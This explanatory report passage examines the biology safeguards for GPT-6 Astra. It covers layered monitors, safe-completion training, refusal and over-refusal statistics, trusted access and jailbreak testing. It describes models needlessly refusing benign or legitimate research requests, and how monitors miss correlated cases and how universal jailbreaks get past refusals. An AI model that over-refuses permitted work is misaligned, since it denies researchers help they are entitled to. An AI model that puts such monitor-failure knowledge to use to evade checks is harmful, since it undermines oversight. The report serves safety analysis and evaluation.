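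In cybersecurity, OpenAI did tighten its controls on Astra while it was still uncertain whether the model was Critical. But in that case test results and expert assessments both pointed to a large rise in Astra's cyber abilities, whereas its scores on the biological design tests were low and mostly flat. The precedent supports precaution when there are strong signs of danger, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to assume a model is Critical whenever a test is imperfect.

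Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident that they don't", and says he would worry more if they weren't already rated Critical in cybersecurity. The controls that came with that rating also make it harder to steal an Astra model for use in biology. A precautionary Critical rating in biology would require OpenAI to add fewer controls now than it would have a year ago, because many of the controls required during development are already in place.

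## Refusal training and misuse monitoring

At the High level, OpenAI has to prevent GPT-6 Astra from giving novices dangerous help while letting everyone else keep using it normally. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection: the model's training, automatic checks on its output, and action against accounts.

### What happens to a request

Suppose someone asks Astra why an experiment with a respiratory virus went wrong. The person may well be working on a vaccine. But OpenAI names troubleshooting of this kind as an example of dual-use help that it restricts for the general public. The request can meet five layers:

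1. Astra answers in the way its training has taught it, which for a question like this usually means general points without the practical detail a novice would need.
2. While Astra is writing, activation classifiers look for patterns in its internal activity that suggest harmful content is coming. If they find any, the system pauses the output while a separate check examines the content, and the answer then either resumes or stops.
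3. A fast topic classifier decides whether the conversation concerns one of the restricted areas. Most conversations don't and go no further.
4. A slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, works out which category of threat the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks it if the category is high-risk.
5. If the account reaches a set level of risk, automated systems review it in more depth, and in some cases staff do too.

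Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced classifiers that read these activations in GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. It has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. The pausing system runs only in higher-risk uses, while the topic classifier and the safety reasoner cover all conversations.

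OpenAI uses the monitor to restrict some dual-use help that the model does not refuse by itself, so Astra may write an answer that the safety reasoner then blocks. One advantage is that the company can relax the monitor for vetted biologists without training a different model.

Short of suspending or banning an account, OpenAI can watch it more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or cut off advanced biology help without restricting the rest of the product. It can also switch on a more cautious policy that it has trained Astra to follow in high-risk situations, including when an account looks suspicious. OpenAI suspends or bans accounts in more worrying cases, and in 2025 it said it might notify the police in egregious ones.

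Many people use Astra through another company's app. Banning the app would punish all its users for one person's behaviour, so OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each user's requests. OpenAI can then act against only the user responsible. It still calls account enforcement a coarse tool in a field where so much legitimate work looks suspicious.

### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models to either fully answer a sensitive request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement for this method, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. The old method taught a model to judge the user's intention, which is often impossible to tell from a question. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a question about setting off fireworks but refused a more suspicious-sounding question that asked for the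 same information.

A safe completion is a limited answer that helps as far as the safety policy allows. The new training gives a model three options:

| Request | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless | A full answer |
| Restricted, but not wholly forbidden | General guidance without operational detail |
| Impossible to answer safely, even in part | A polite refusal, with a reason and a safer alternative |

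In biology, the middle option matters most because the danger often lies in the details. A student who asks how a class of viruses enters cells can get an explanation, but not step-by-step help with growing a dangerous virus. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to provide even general information it would give others.

OpenAI teaches this behaviour in two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of good reasoning and good answers, which another model produced with the safety policy in front of it. In the second, the model writes its own answers, and two scoring models rate each one from 0 to 1, for safety (*s*) and for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is

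*r* = *h* × *s*.

To illustrate with made-up scores, a dangerous answer that does everything the user asked (*h* = 1, *s* = 0) gets a reward of 0, a bare refusal (*h* = 0.1, *s* = 1) gets 0.1, and a useful but limited answer (*h* = 0.6, *s* = 1) gets 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. A refusal can also score well on helpfulness if it includes a reason and a sensible alternative.

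A drawback of multiplying the scores is that a very helpful answer that slightly breaks the policy (*h* = 0.9, *s* = 0.8) would earn 0.72, more than the limited answer. Whether this matters depends on how sharply the safety score falls when an answer includes a little too much detail.

Yuan and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, covering biology and many other sensitive subjects. They trained two versions of one model that differed only in the safety method. The version with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, but part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with some safety advice a higher one. The improvement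 on dual-use prompts is better evidence that the method works.

### How often Astra responds safely

OpenAI tests biology refusals with prompts held out of training. Some are invented, some come from people hired to attack the model, and some come from real use. OpenAI sorts the prompts into severe, dual-use and benign requests. For severe and dual-use requests, the score is the share of responses that were safe, counting safe completions as well as refusals. For benign requests, the score is the share that the model did not needlessly refuse.

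| Kind of request | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 0.900 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | 0.848 | 0.696 | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

Out of 1,000 severe requests, GPT-5.6 Sol would give an unsafe response to 57 and Astra to 2. The figures for dual-use requests are 89 and 30. Astra would also needlessly refuse 22 out of 1,000 benign requests, twice as many as Sol.

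The table includes a benign row because, as OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out, a model can be safe by refusing everything. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 on severe and dual-use requests but refused about 30% of the benign ones. OpenAI then made its models more willing to help, and the safety scores fell for two releases. Astra is the first of these models to score above 0.96 in all three rows.

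OpenAI gives no sample sizes with these scores, so the small rise in needless refusals could be chance. The fall in unsafe responses to severe requests is large enough that chance is much less likely. But the scores depend heavily on which questions the tester chooses. OpenAI reports that when SecureBio used its own questions, Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse.

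Refusal behaviour can also get worse from one version to the next. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and then adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

### Why OpenAI trains the layers separately

OpenAI keeps Astra's refusal training separate from its classifiers and account checks "to decorrelate our safeguards", so that the layers make different mistakes.

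Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and either one alone can stop a request. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first layer lets 100 through. If the layers' mistakes are independent, the second catches 90 of those 100, and together they miss 1%. If both layers miss exactly the same requests, the second catches none of the 100, so the combined miss rate stays at 10% and the second layer adds only expense and false alarms.

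Real layers fall somewhere in between. OpenAI's results for the GPT-5.6 monitor give some idea of where, because the company reported how often it caught dangerous examples from the prompt, from the model's answer and overall:

| Part of the monitor | Share caught | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Answer | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 5.2% |

The overall figure is higher than both of the others, so it presumably counts an example as caught if either check flagged it. Together, the two checks would have missed about 1.3% if their mistakes were independent and 10.3% if their mistakes overlapped completely. They actually missed 5.2%, about four times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent, although the second check still halved the misses.

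Two parts of one monitor probably share more mistakes than a monitor and the model's own training do, but separate training can't make layers fully independent. If OpenAI's experts overlooked a type of dangerous request when they wrote the policy, the model and the monitor would both be likely to miss it. Some requests are also harder for any system to judge. So it would be a mistake to multiply Astra's 0.2% failure rate on severe requests by a monitor's 5.2% and conclude that only about one such request in 10,000 gets a dangerous answer.

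Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show why a second layer of safeguards is useful. On one SecureBio test, an early version with its biology classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models tested this way had refused all of them. Every version with the full production safeguards blocked every request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused every request on the test without the classifiers. If OpenAI had released the early version, ordinary users would have faced only one working layer, and trusted users for whom OpenAI had relaxed the classifiers might have faced none.

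### Why most alerts are false

A monitor that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert, because so few people want to misuse biology. Suppose a company sees a million biology conversations, ten of them dangerous, and its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag nine dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

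| | Dangerous | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the first check | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Also flagged by a second check of the same quality | About 8 | About 100 |

After the first check, about one alert in 1,100 is real. A company that banned every flagged account would lock out roughly 10,000 innocent people to stop nine actual misusers. After the second check, about one alert in 13 is real, and a small team could review every alert.

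With the second check, the monitor blocks a conversation only if both checks flag it, so it also misses more dangerous conversations, about 19% instead of 10% if the checks make mistakes independently. Letting any one layer stop an answer results in fewer misses but more false alarms than requiring several stages to agree. OpenAI uses both arrangements. Either the model or the monitor can stop an answer, but inside the monitor, the safety reasoner reviews a conversation only if the topic classifier passes it on. To limit the misses this causes, OpenAI runs several topic classifiers and passes the conversation on if any of them flags it.

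The same arithmetic explains why OpenAI looks for patterns before it bans anyone. One flagged question is very weak evidence against a person, but repeated attempts to get practical help that the policy forbids are much stronger evidence, since an innocent user is less likely to keep triggering the monitor. Repeated flags are still weaker evidence than they first appear, because a virologist's ordinary work might set off the monitor every day, and the tenth false alarm about the same project adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

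### Friction across many requests

OpenAI doesn't expect to block every dangerous answer. It thinks a novice would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about a single response that gets past one safeguard. Refusals, blocks and bans are meant to obstruct the novice enough that the whole effort fails.

Fairly weak protection on each request can add up to strong protection against a long project. Suppose each request for restricted help has a 10% chance of getting through, and each blocked request has a 2% chance of leading to a ban. Someone who needs a single answer will get it before being banned about 85% of the time, while someone who needs 20 different answers will get them all only about 4% of the time.

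OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis. Participants with AI in the Active Site laboratory trial consulted it many times a day, which offers some support. But the trial measured how much help novices asked for, not how much they needed. The friction also depends on users having to get past the safeguards anew on each attempt. Most of it would disappear if one jailbreak worked on every request, or if banned users could regain access.

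Trained people may need fewer answers, which is a bigger problem for the theory. The threat model for GPT-5.6 included experts who want help to create, modify and deploy known threats, as well as the novices in the High definition. An expert stuck at a single point might need only one good answer, and the safeguards would then give much less protection than the arithmetic above implies. OpenAI has also begun testing its safeguards on six tasks that stand in for help with novel threats. In early results, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts written by people attempting the tasks. That rate would be a considerable obstacle to someone who needs 20 answers, but it is less reassuring at the Critical level, where one success could matter a great deal.

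### Anthropic's and Google's monitors

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about the drawbacks of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained on many example conversations. A language model generates these from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the filters.

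One classifier checked what the user wrote, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. The system used 23.7% more computing power than the model alone and raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals is modest, but the extra computing is large for a company serving millions of people.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues in January 2026, describes an Anthropic system that needs less computation. Like OpenAI's, it screens everything with lightweight classifiers and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. Some of the lightweight classifiers use the model's internal activity, and the second-stage classifier reads the question and answer together. Using two stages and the internal readings cut computation to a fortieth of what running a full classifier on every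 exchange would need. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million conversations. If ten of those conversations were dangerous, at least 490 of the refusals would be mistakes, though that is far fewer than the 10,000 in the invented example.

These figures don't show whether Anthropic's monitor is better than OpenAI's. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported the share of difficult, dangerous examples that its monitor caught, but not how often it blocked harmless conversations. Anthropic's 0.05% instead measures how often its system interferes with normal use. A company can improve either number by making the other worse, so a fair comparison would need both numbers from each company, measured on the same conversations.

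Google DeepMind's 2025 framework named similar protections, including safety training, filters and detection for misuse, and procedures for responding to it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google had also begun to use classifiers that read Gemini's internal activity. The researchers got the best balance of accuracy and running cost by pairing these classifiers with a language model as a second check. They tested the design on cyberattacks, so the results are evidence that it is practical but don't show how well it works in biology.

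All three companies have thus settled on much the same design, largely because of cost. Reading a model's internal activity takes little extra computation, since the model produces it anyway, whereas having a second model reason about every answer would be expensive. Because the designs are so similar, an undiscovered weakness could affect all three.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

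Monitoring doesn't prevent misuse of a stolen model, and a thief could also try to train away the model's refusals. Filtering the training data is meant to address this by removing dangerous material before the model learns from it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on filtered text. A keyword list flagged documents that might be dangerous, and a classifier examined those more closely. The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats than unfiltered ones but did about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). Safety methods that developers apply after training lasted less than a tenth as long.

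Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that filtering reduced a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Even the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so it is hard to predict the effect on a model as capable as Astra.

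Filtering out whole documents also removes the harmless biology in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. This did less damage to related knowledge than removing whole documents, and filtering became more effective as models got larger. Their largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with roughly 1/7,000 of the computing power. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones.

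OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, the models it released in August 2025 for anyone to download. Filtering is especially useful for these models because OpenAI can't monitor them on other people's computers. In its account of Astra's training data, OpenAI mentions filtering, including to reduce personal information, but doesn't mention biology.

Filtering would protect Astra less than it protects a model that works offline. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool, and Astra can search the web. A very capable model might also infer some of the filtered material from the ordinary biology that remained. A company can adjust a monitor for a vetted vaccine laboratory by changing a setting, but to restore filtered knowledge it would have to train a second model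 or give the laboratory's model the material in some other way.

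## Who gets access, and to what

OpenAI can relax its monitor for a vetted vaccine laboratory, but it first has to decide which laboratories to vet and what to allow them.

### What restrictions cost biologists

Medical researchers have to ask many of the questions that worry AI developers. A team working on a vaccine may need to grow the target virus, and when the cultures fail, the team needs the same troubleshooting help that OpenAI withholds from the public.

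Astra responded safely to 97% of dual-use requests in OpenAI's own tests, which gives some idea of how much the safeguards could hinder legitimate researchers. Those refusals and limited answers are successes if the person asking is a novice with bad intentions, but many are failures if the person is a virologist, who may have asked to get the missing detail.

A low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate among researchers in restricted fields. Anthropic's newer filters refused about 500 ordinary conversations in a million. If 1,000 of those million conversations came from such researchers, and all the refusals fell on them, half of their conversations would be refused.

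Evidence from working biologists that safeguards hinder their research is mostly anecdotal. On OpenAI's forum, csernab raised the problem for users of the company's coding tool in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, and a reply pointed to the application form for trusted access. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page about less restricted access, that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Neither source quantifies the problem. OpenAI could count blocked requests from known research institutions, which would be better evidence than complaints because people who give up on a tool don't always say so.

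### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI has two main access routes for biologists. One gives vetted organizations its ordinary models with fewer restrictions, and the other gives them GPT-Rosalind, a separate series of models for life-science research.

The first route is open to organizations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the applicant to have a verifiable identity, a verifiable connection to the organization and the authority to act for it. The proposed research must fit the organization's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents before it approves the application and at any time afterwards.

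Permitted uses include vaccine and drug development, genomics, public health, biosafety and supervised teaching. But each organization may use its access only for the activities in its approved application.

The terms don't list the limits that OpenAI lifts, but its help page on special access gives a general rule. Selected institutions with service agreements get more detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI still blocks content associated with weapons or other acute risks. It continues to monitor these users closely.

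In return for access, OpenAI expects organizations to have channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. A named person must oversee the access and watch for insider threats. If the organization suspects misuse or a compromised account, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

### GPT-Rosalind

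OpenAI launched the specialist GPT-Rosalind series in April 2026. According to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the series left research preview on September 11 and became available worldwide to eligible organizations, which also receive new versions as they come out. The latest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, followed on October 30, and OpenAI again included trust-based access among its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a subscription doesn't include the model, and only approved users can have it.

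OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes in detail the arrangement for the version released in June. OpenAI trained that model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and it did not use the automated monitors that block unsafe answers as the model writes them. It still trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. For most other requests, the main safeguard was OpenAI's choice of customers.

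Before approving a customer, OpenAI reviewed the customer's mission, intended use, governance and ability to control access. Applicants outside government also went through business verification and compliance screening. Selected government bodies had their own route for work such as biodefence and public-health preparedness.

After approval, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse with automated classifiers, information from customers and, where available, specialist review. It also looked for use that didn't match the customer's approved purpose. Monitoring approved customers has an advantage over monitoring the general public, because OpenAI knows what each customer is supposed to be doing. If a laboratory approved for cancer research started asking detailed questions about respiratory viruses, the change would be informative even if each question had an innocent explanation.

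GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was somewhat better than the ordinary GPT-5.5 at practical laboratory questions, scoring 63.2% against 55.8% on a test of how changes in a procedure affect its results. But OpenAI had not specifically trained it on virology, and it did worse than GPT-5.5 on the virology troubleshooting test. Virologists with access probably benefited mainly from fewer refusals rather than from any greater knowledge in the model.

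### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic instead divides access by putting different safeguards on one model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, while organizations in fields such as biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Product | Who can use it | Treatment of biology requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | The public | Limited answers to dual-use questions; blocking as the model writes |
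| OpenAI's ordinary models with special access | Vetted institutions | More detailed dual-use answers; weapons-related content still blocked |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Approved organizations | Few refusals and no real-time blocking; help with weapons still refused |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public | Strong safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved organizations | Looser safeguards |

Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 judgements apply to both. The risks differ because each has different safeguards and users. Fable's public release therefore doesn't imply that Anthropic considers it less capable in biology than Mythos.

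Selling one model in two forms also makes it easier to move a customer between them. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a differently trained model, so OpenAI couldn't restore its missing refusals just by switching the monitors back on.

### Insiders, stolen accounts and excluded laboratories

Vetting an organization doesn't show that everyone in it can be trusted. After letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. The scientist died before a trial, so no court tested that conclusion. Still, an employee of such a laboratory would pass most checks based only on the institution.

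The number of malicious insiders is probably very small. Suppose OpenAI approved 1,000 organizations with 50 users each. At Righetti's rough guess of the rate for capable graduates, those 50,000 users would make one attempt about every 670 years. A trained insider with a laboratory would be much more likely to succeed than a novice, but the rate of attempts would have to be hundreds of times higher before insiders at approved organizations became a frequent problem.

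Stolen accounts are likely to be more common. If each of the 1,000 organizations had a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, about ten would do so in a typical year. Most thieves would be after money or data, but one who wanted help with a weapon would have bypassed the vetting. With GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the thief would also have faced no real-time blocking, so OpenAI might have discovered the misuse only after the model had answered.

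The duty to report within 24 hours helps only once someone notices the theft. OpenAI therefore also required GPT-Rosalind-5.5 customers to give access only to people who needed it, and to remove it when they no longer needed it. With fewer users, there are fewer accounts to steal and unusual activity is easier to spot.

Another problem is that an honest small laboratory could be unable to meet the conditions for access, such as strong governance. A large drug company has security staff, a compliance office and lawyers, but a laboratory with six people may have none of these. OpenAI's terms for trusted access also require most customers to cover certain costs if someone misuses their access and a third party makes a claim.

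Access has also depended on location. At launch, GPT-Rosalind was available only to corporate customers in the United States, as heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reported. Researchers elsewhere had to wait about five months. Such restrictions are a serious problem if the next outbreak starts in a country whose laboratories got access late or not at all.

In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a programme that pays for access for trusted developers of biodefence tools. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories. Sponsorship removes the problem of price, but a laboratory that can't prove it has good security may still be excluded. Some of this unfairness is hard to avoid, because it is riskier for OpenAI to give a less restricted model to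 a laboratory that can't protect its accounts. OpenAI could reduce the burden on small laboratories by letting a university or national health institute manage access for several of them.

### Why developers protect the weights

All these arrangements depend on users reaching the model through the developer's systems. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. The developer then can't monitor the answers or ban the user, and the user can try to train the model to stop refusing requests.

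This is why OpenAI's High standard requires security against theft even before release. Some internal copies are helpful-only versions, which would be more useful to a thief than the public model because they have no refusals to remove.

Most of the controls that OpenAI requires for High models are those of a well-run security department, such as encryption, divided networks, isolated workloads and staff on call at all hours. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, which makes it harder for one dishonest employee to weaken the defences. OpenAI doesn't say which attackers these practices should stop, so a company could follow every item and still lose its weights to a state intelligence service. By contrast, Anthropic's recommendation for the industry at CB-2 refers to a RAND security level defined partly by the kind of attacker it should resist.

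Theft is also hard to reverse. OpenAI can close a stolen customer account within minutes of discovering the theft, but it cannot recall a copied file.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. Researchers can then study the model closely, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data to another company. Laboratories that can't meet the conditions for trusted access may benefit most. But publishing the weights removes or weakens most of the safeguards OpenAI relies on for Astra.

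| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
| --- | --- |
| Refusal training | Remains until someone trains it away |
| Classifiers and blocking | Work only if the person running the model keeps them on |
| Account reviews and bans | Unavailable to the developer for copies run elsewhere |
| Vetting of users | None |
| Filtering of training data | Remains, but users can supply the missing information |
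| Later corrections | The developer can publish a new version but can't replace existing copies |

The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to rely mainly on the model's lack of dangerous capability. The developer also has to consider what the model could do after someone modifies it.

OpenAI took this approach with its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It first found that the larger model fell below its indicative thresholds for High. Its researchers then trained that model further to make it as capable in biology as they could, as a skilled attacker might. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach High. The further-trained model generally did worse than o3, which OpenAI had also placed below that level.

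This was a much more relevant test than measuring how often the published model refused. OpenAI probably had better training methods than most attackers would, so the result had some margin for error. But that margin will shrink as methods improve, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if a later test has a different result.

OpenAI also compared the modified model, which it had trained to be better at biology, with existing open models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing model came close to it without special training. The leading Chinese models were therefore already near its level, though still below High on OpenAI's reading of the evidence.

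By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the best closed models by some months. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the average delay was about three months, though the present delay could be longer or shorter. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. Unless open models trail by more than 17 months, some of them should be about as capable overall by December 2026 as ChatGPT agent was.

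By the same reasoning, an open model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear around December 2026 if the delay is three months, or around September 2027 if it is a year.

A model's overall capability is an imperfect guide to its capability in biology. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the virology test but did worse on very specialised questions, so a Chinese model could match a closed one in programming or mathematics and still be well behind it in the laboratory knowledge that matters for High. The estimate of 17 months is therefore a reason to suspect that open models have reached High, but it doesn't establish it. To check, researchers would need to train away the leading Chinese models' refusals and give them the same biology tests. Unlike with Astra, outside scientists can do this without the developer's permission.

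If such a model turned out to be High, restricting Astra would still keep the stronger model from attackers for a time, but it wouldn't stop them from using the weaker one already on their computers. Protection against the weaker model would have to come from somewhere other than AI companies, such as synthetic DNA suppliers that screen orders regardless of which model a customer has used.

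## When safeguards count as sufficient

Before OpenAI releases a model rated High in biology, it has to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's framework doesn't state how small the remaining risk must be.

### A standard without a number

When OpenAI announced the framework in April 2025, it promised "stronger requirements" for deciding when safeguards are sufficient in practice. Most of these requirements are procedural. Staff list the plausible ways a launch could lead to severe harm and match each one with safeguards. They then choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set a passing score in advance. Previously, OpenAI reran its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed. A model that refused every test question would have looked harmless, even if a simple trick could bypass its refusals.

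OpenAI may have precise standards internally, but outsiders can't check them. The public summary of Astra's Safeguards Report describes the protections and gives many test results, but not the pass marks or an estimate of the remaining risk.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called the standard "super vague" and pointed out that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be enough at any level of capability. The criticism is fair, because the phrase alone requires only that the safeguards be good enough.

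A numerical limit on risk would be hard to apply, though. Suppose OpenAI accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model would enable a catastrophic attack, and that one attacker in 100 would succeed with the model's full help. If ten people a year tried, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of them. If one person tried every ten years, stopping 90% would be enough. Those two rates of attempts differ by a factor of 100, and experts' estimates of the danger differ by far more, so two people could agree on the limit and still disagree about whether Astra's safeguards meet it.

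Publishing the pass marks for individual tests would be easier, because OpenAI wouldn't have to estimate how many attackers exist. For example, it could announce before a launch what share of hazardous requests the full system must block.

### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the model's capability, the harm that could follow, the evidence about the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend release or ask for more testing. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can propose stronger ones or a more limited launch. OpenAI asks the group to keep any further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

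OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. It can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has final say over the group's decisions.

Only OpenAI's board can reverse leadership's decisions or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and demand reports. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, notes that the committee's sole duty is to OpenAI's mission and that it "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. Such a power would help only if the committee learned of a problem in time and was willing to delay a valuable product.

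Employees provide a weaker check. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material, and they can report suspected violations.

For Astra, the group made its recommendation and leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The system card reports this outcome but not whether anyone in the group disagreed.

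Anthropic argues in its risk reports that the risk from its models is acceptable given their capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI specifies in advance more of what a Safeguards Report must contain, including any notable limitations in the evidence, while Anthropic has more freedom in how it argues. Both companies write their own arguments and choose much of the evidence.

Outside reviewers have published their criticisms of Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, so readers can see where they think the argument is weak. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also ask independent experts for their opinions, but it doesn't have to, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish those opinions.

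### Attacks on Astra's refusals

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. To measure resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI gave several models the same fixed set of hostile prompts. It turned off the classifiers and other protections outside the models, so the scores measure only the resistance that came from the models' training.

| Model | Refused, severe biology prompts | 95% interval |
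| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.1% | 8.8% to 15.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.3% | 7.4% to 13.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.2% | 96.8% to 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.3% | 77.0% to 84.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.0% | 68.3% to 77.2% |

OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so the contrast between 10.3% and 98.2% exaggerates how vulnerable GPT-5.6 Sol is. On OpenAI's ordinary test of severe biology requests, Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time.

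The result is still good evidence that Astra resists attacks that used to work. Astra could have learned to recognize the style of the attacker it trained against, so OpenAI took half of the test prompts from an attacker whose prompts it had kept out of training. OpenAI doesn't report the two halves separately, but even if all of Astra's failures came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra would have refused about 96% of that attacker's prompts.

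A fixed set can't show how Astra would do against someone who studies its answers and adapts. OpenAI therefore also used attackers that could hold a conversation and change tactics, and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt. This standard is much harder to meet, because if each attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

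Universal jailbreaks are the most serious kind because they work unchanged on many different forbidden requests, which removes most of the friction OpenAI relies on. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model of this type, so it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

OpenAI estimates that in one part of its search for such weaknesses, just running Astra took the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single A100, a common AI chip. Its testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard rules, which ordinary attackers can't see. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI added protections against them.

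Four private companies also tried to break the safeguards. They could see which layer had blocked each attempt, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks the companies tried or how much of their work concerned biology, so this result is hard to weigh. As a rough guide, if 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%.

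The difficulty of finding a jailbreak protects against novices only while the person who found it keeps it secret. Once someone posts it online, a novice can copy it. OpenAI's framework therefore lists the time taken to fix a known jailbreak as possible evidence that safeguards work. This figure would be at least as useful to the public as another refusal score.

### Harmful and harmless requests

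SecureBio's BioTIER test measures how well a system separates hazardous biology questions from harmless ones. SecureBio ran it on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards in place.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed benign requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra was safer in this test. It would let through 171 out of 1,000 requests of the first kind, while Sol would let through 338. But Astra would also obstruct legitimate users more often, refusing 47 out of 1,000 benign requests compared with Sol's 10.

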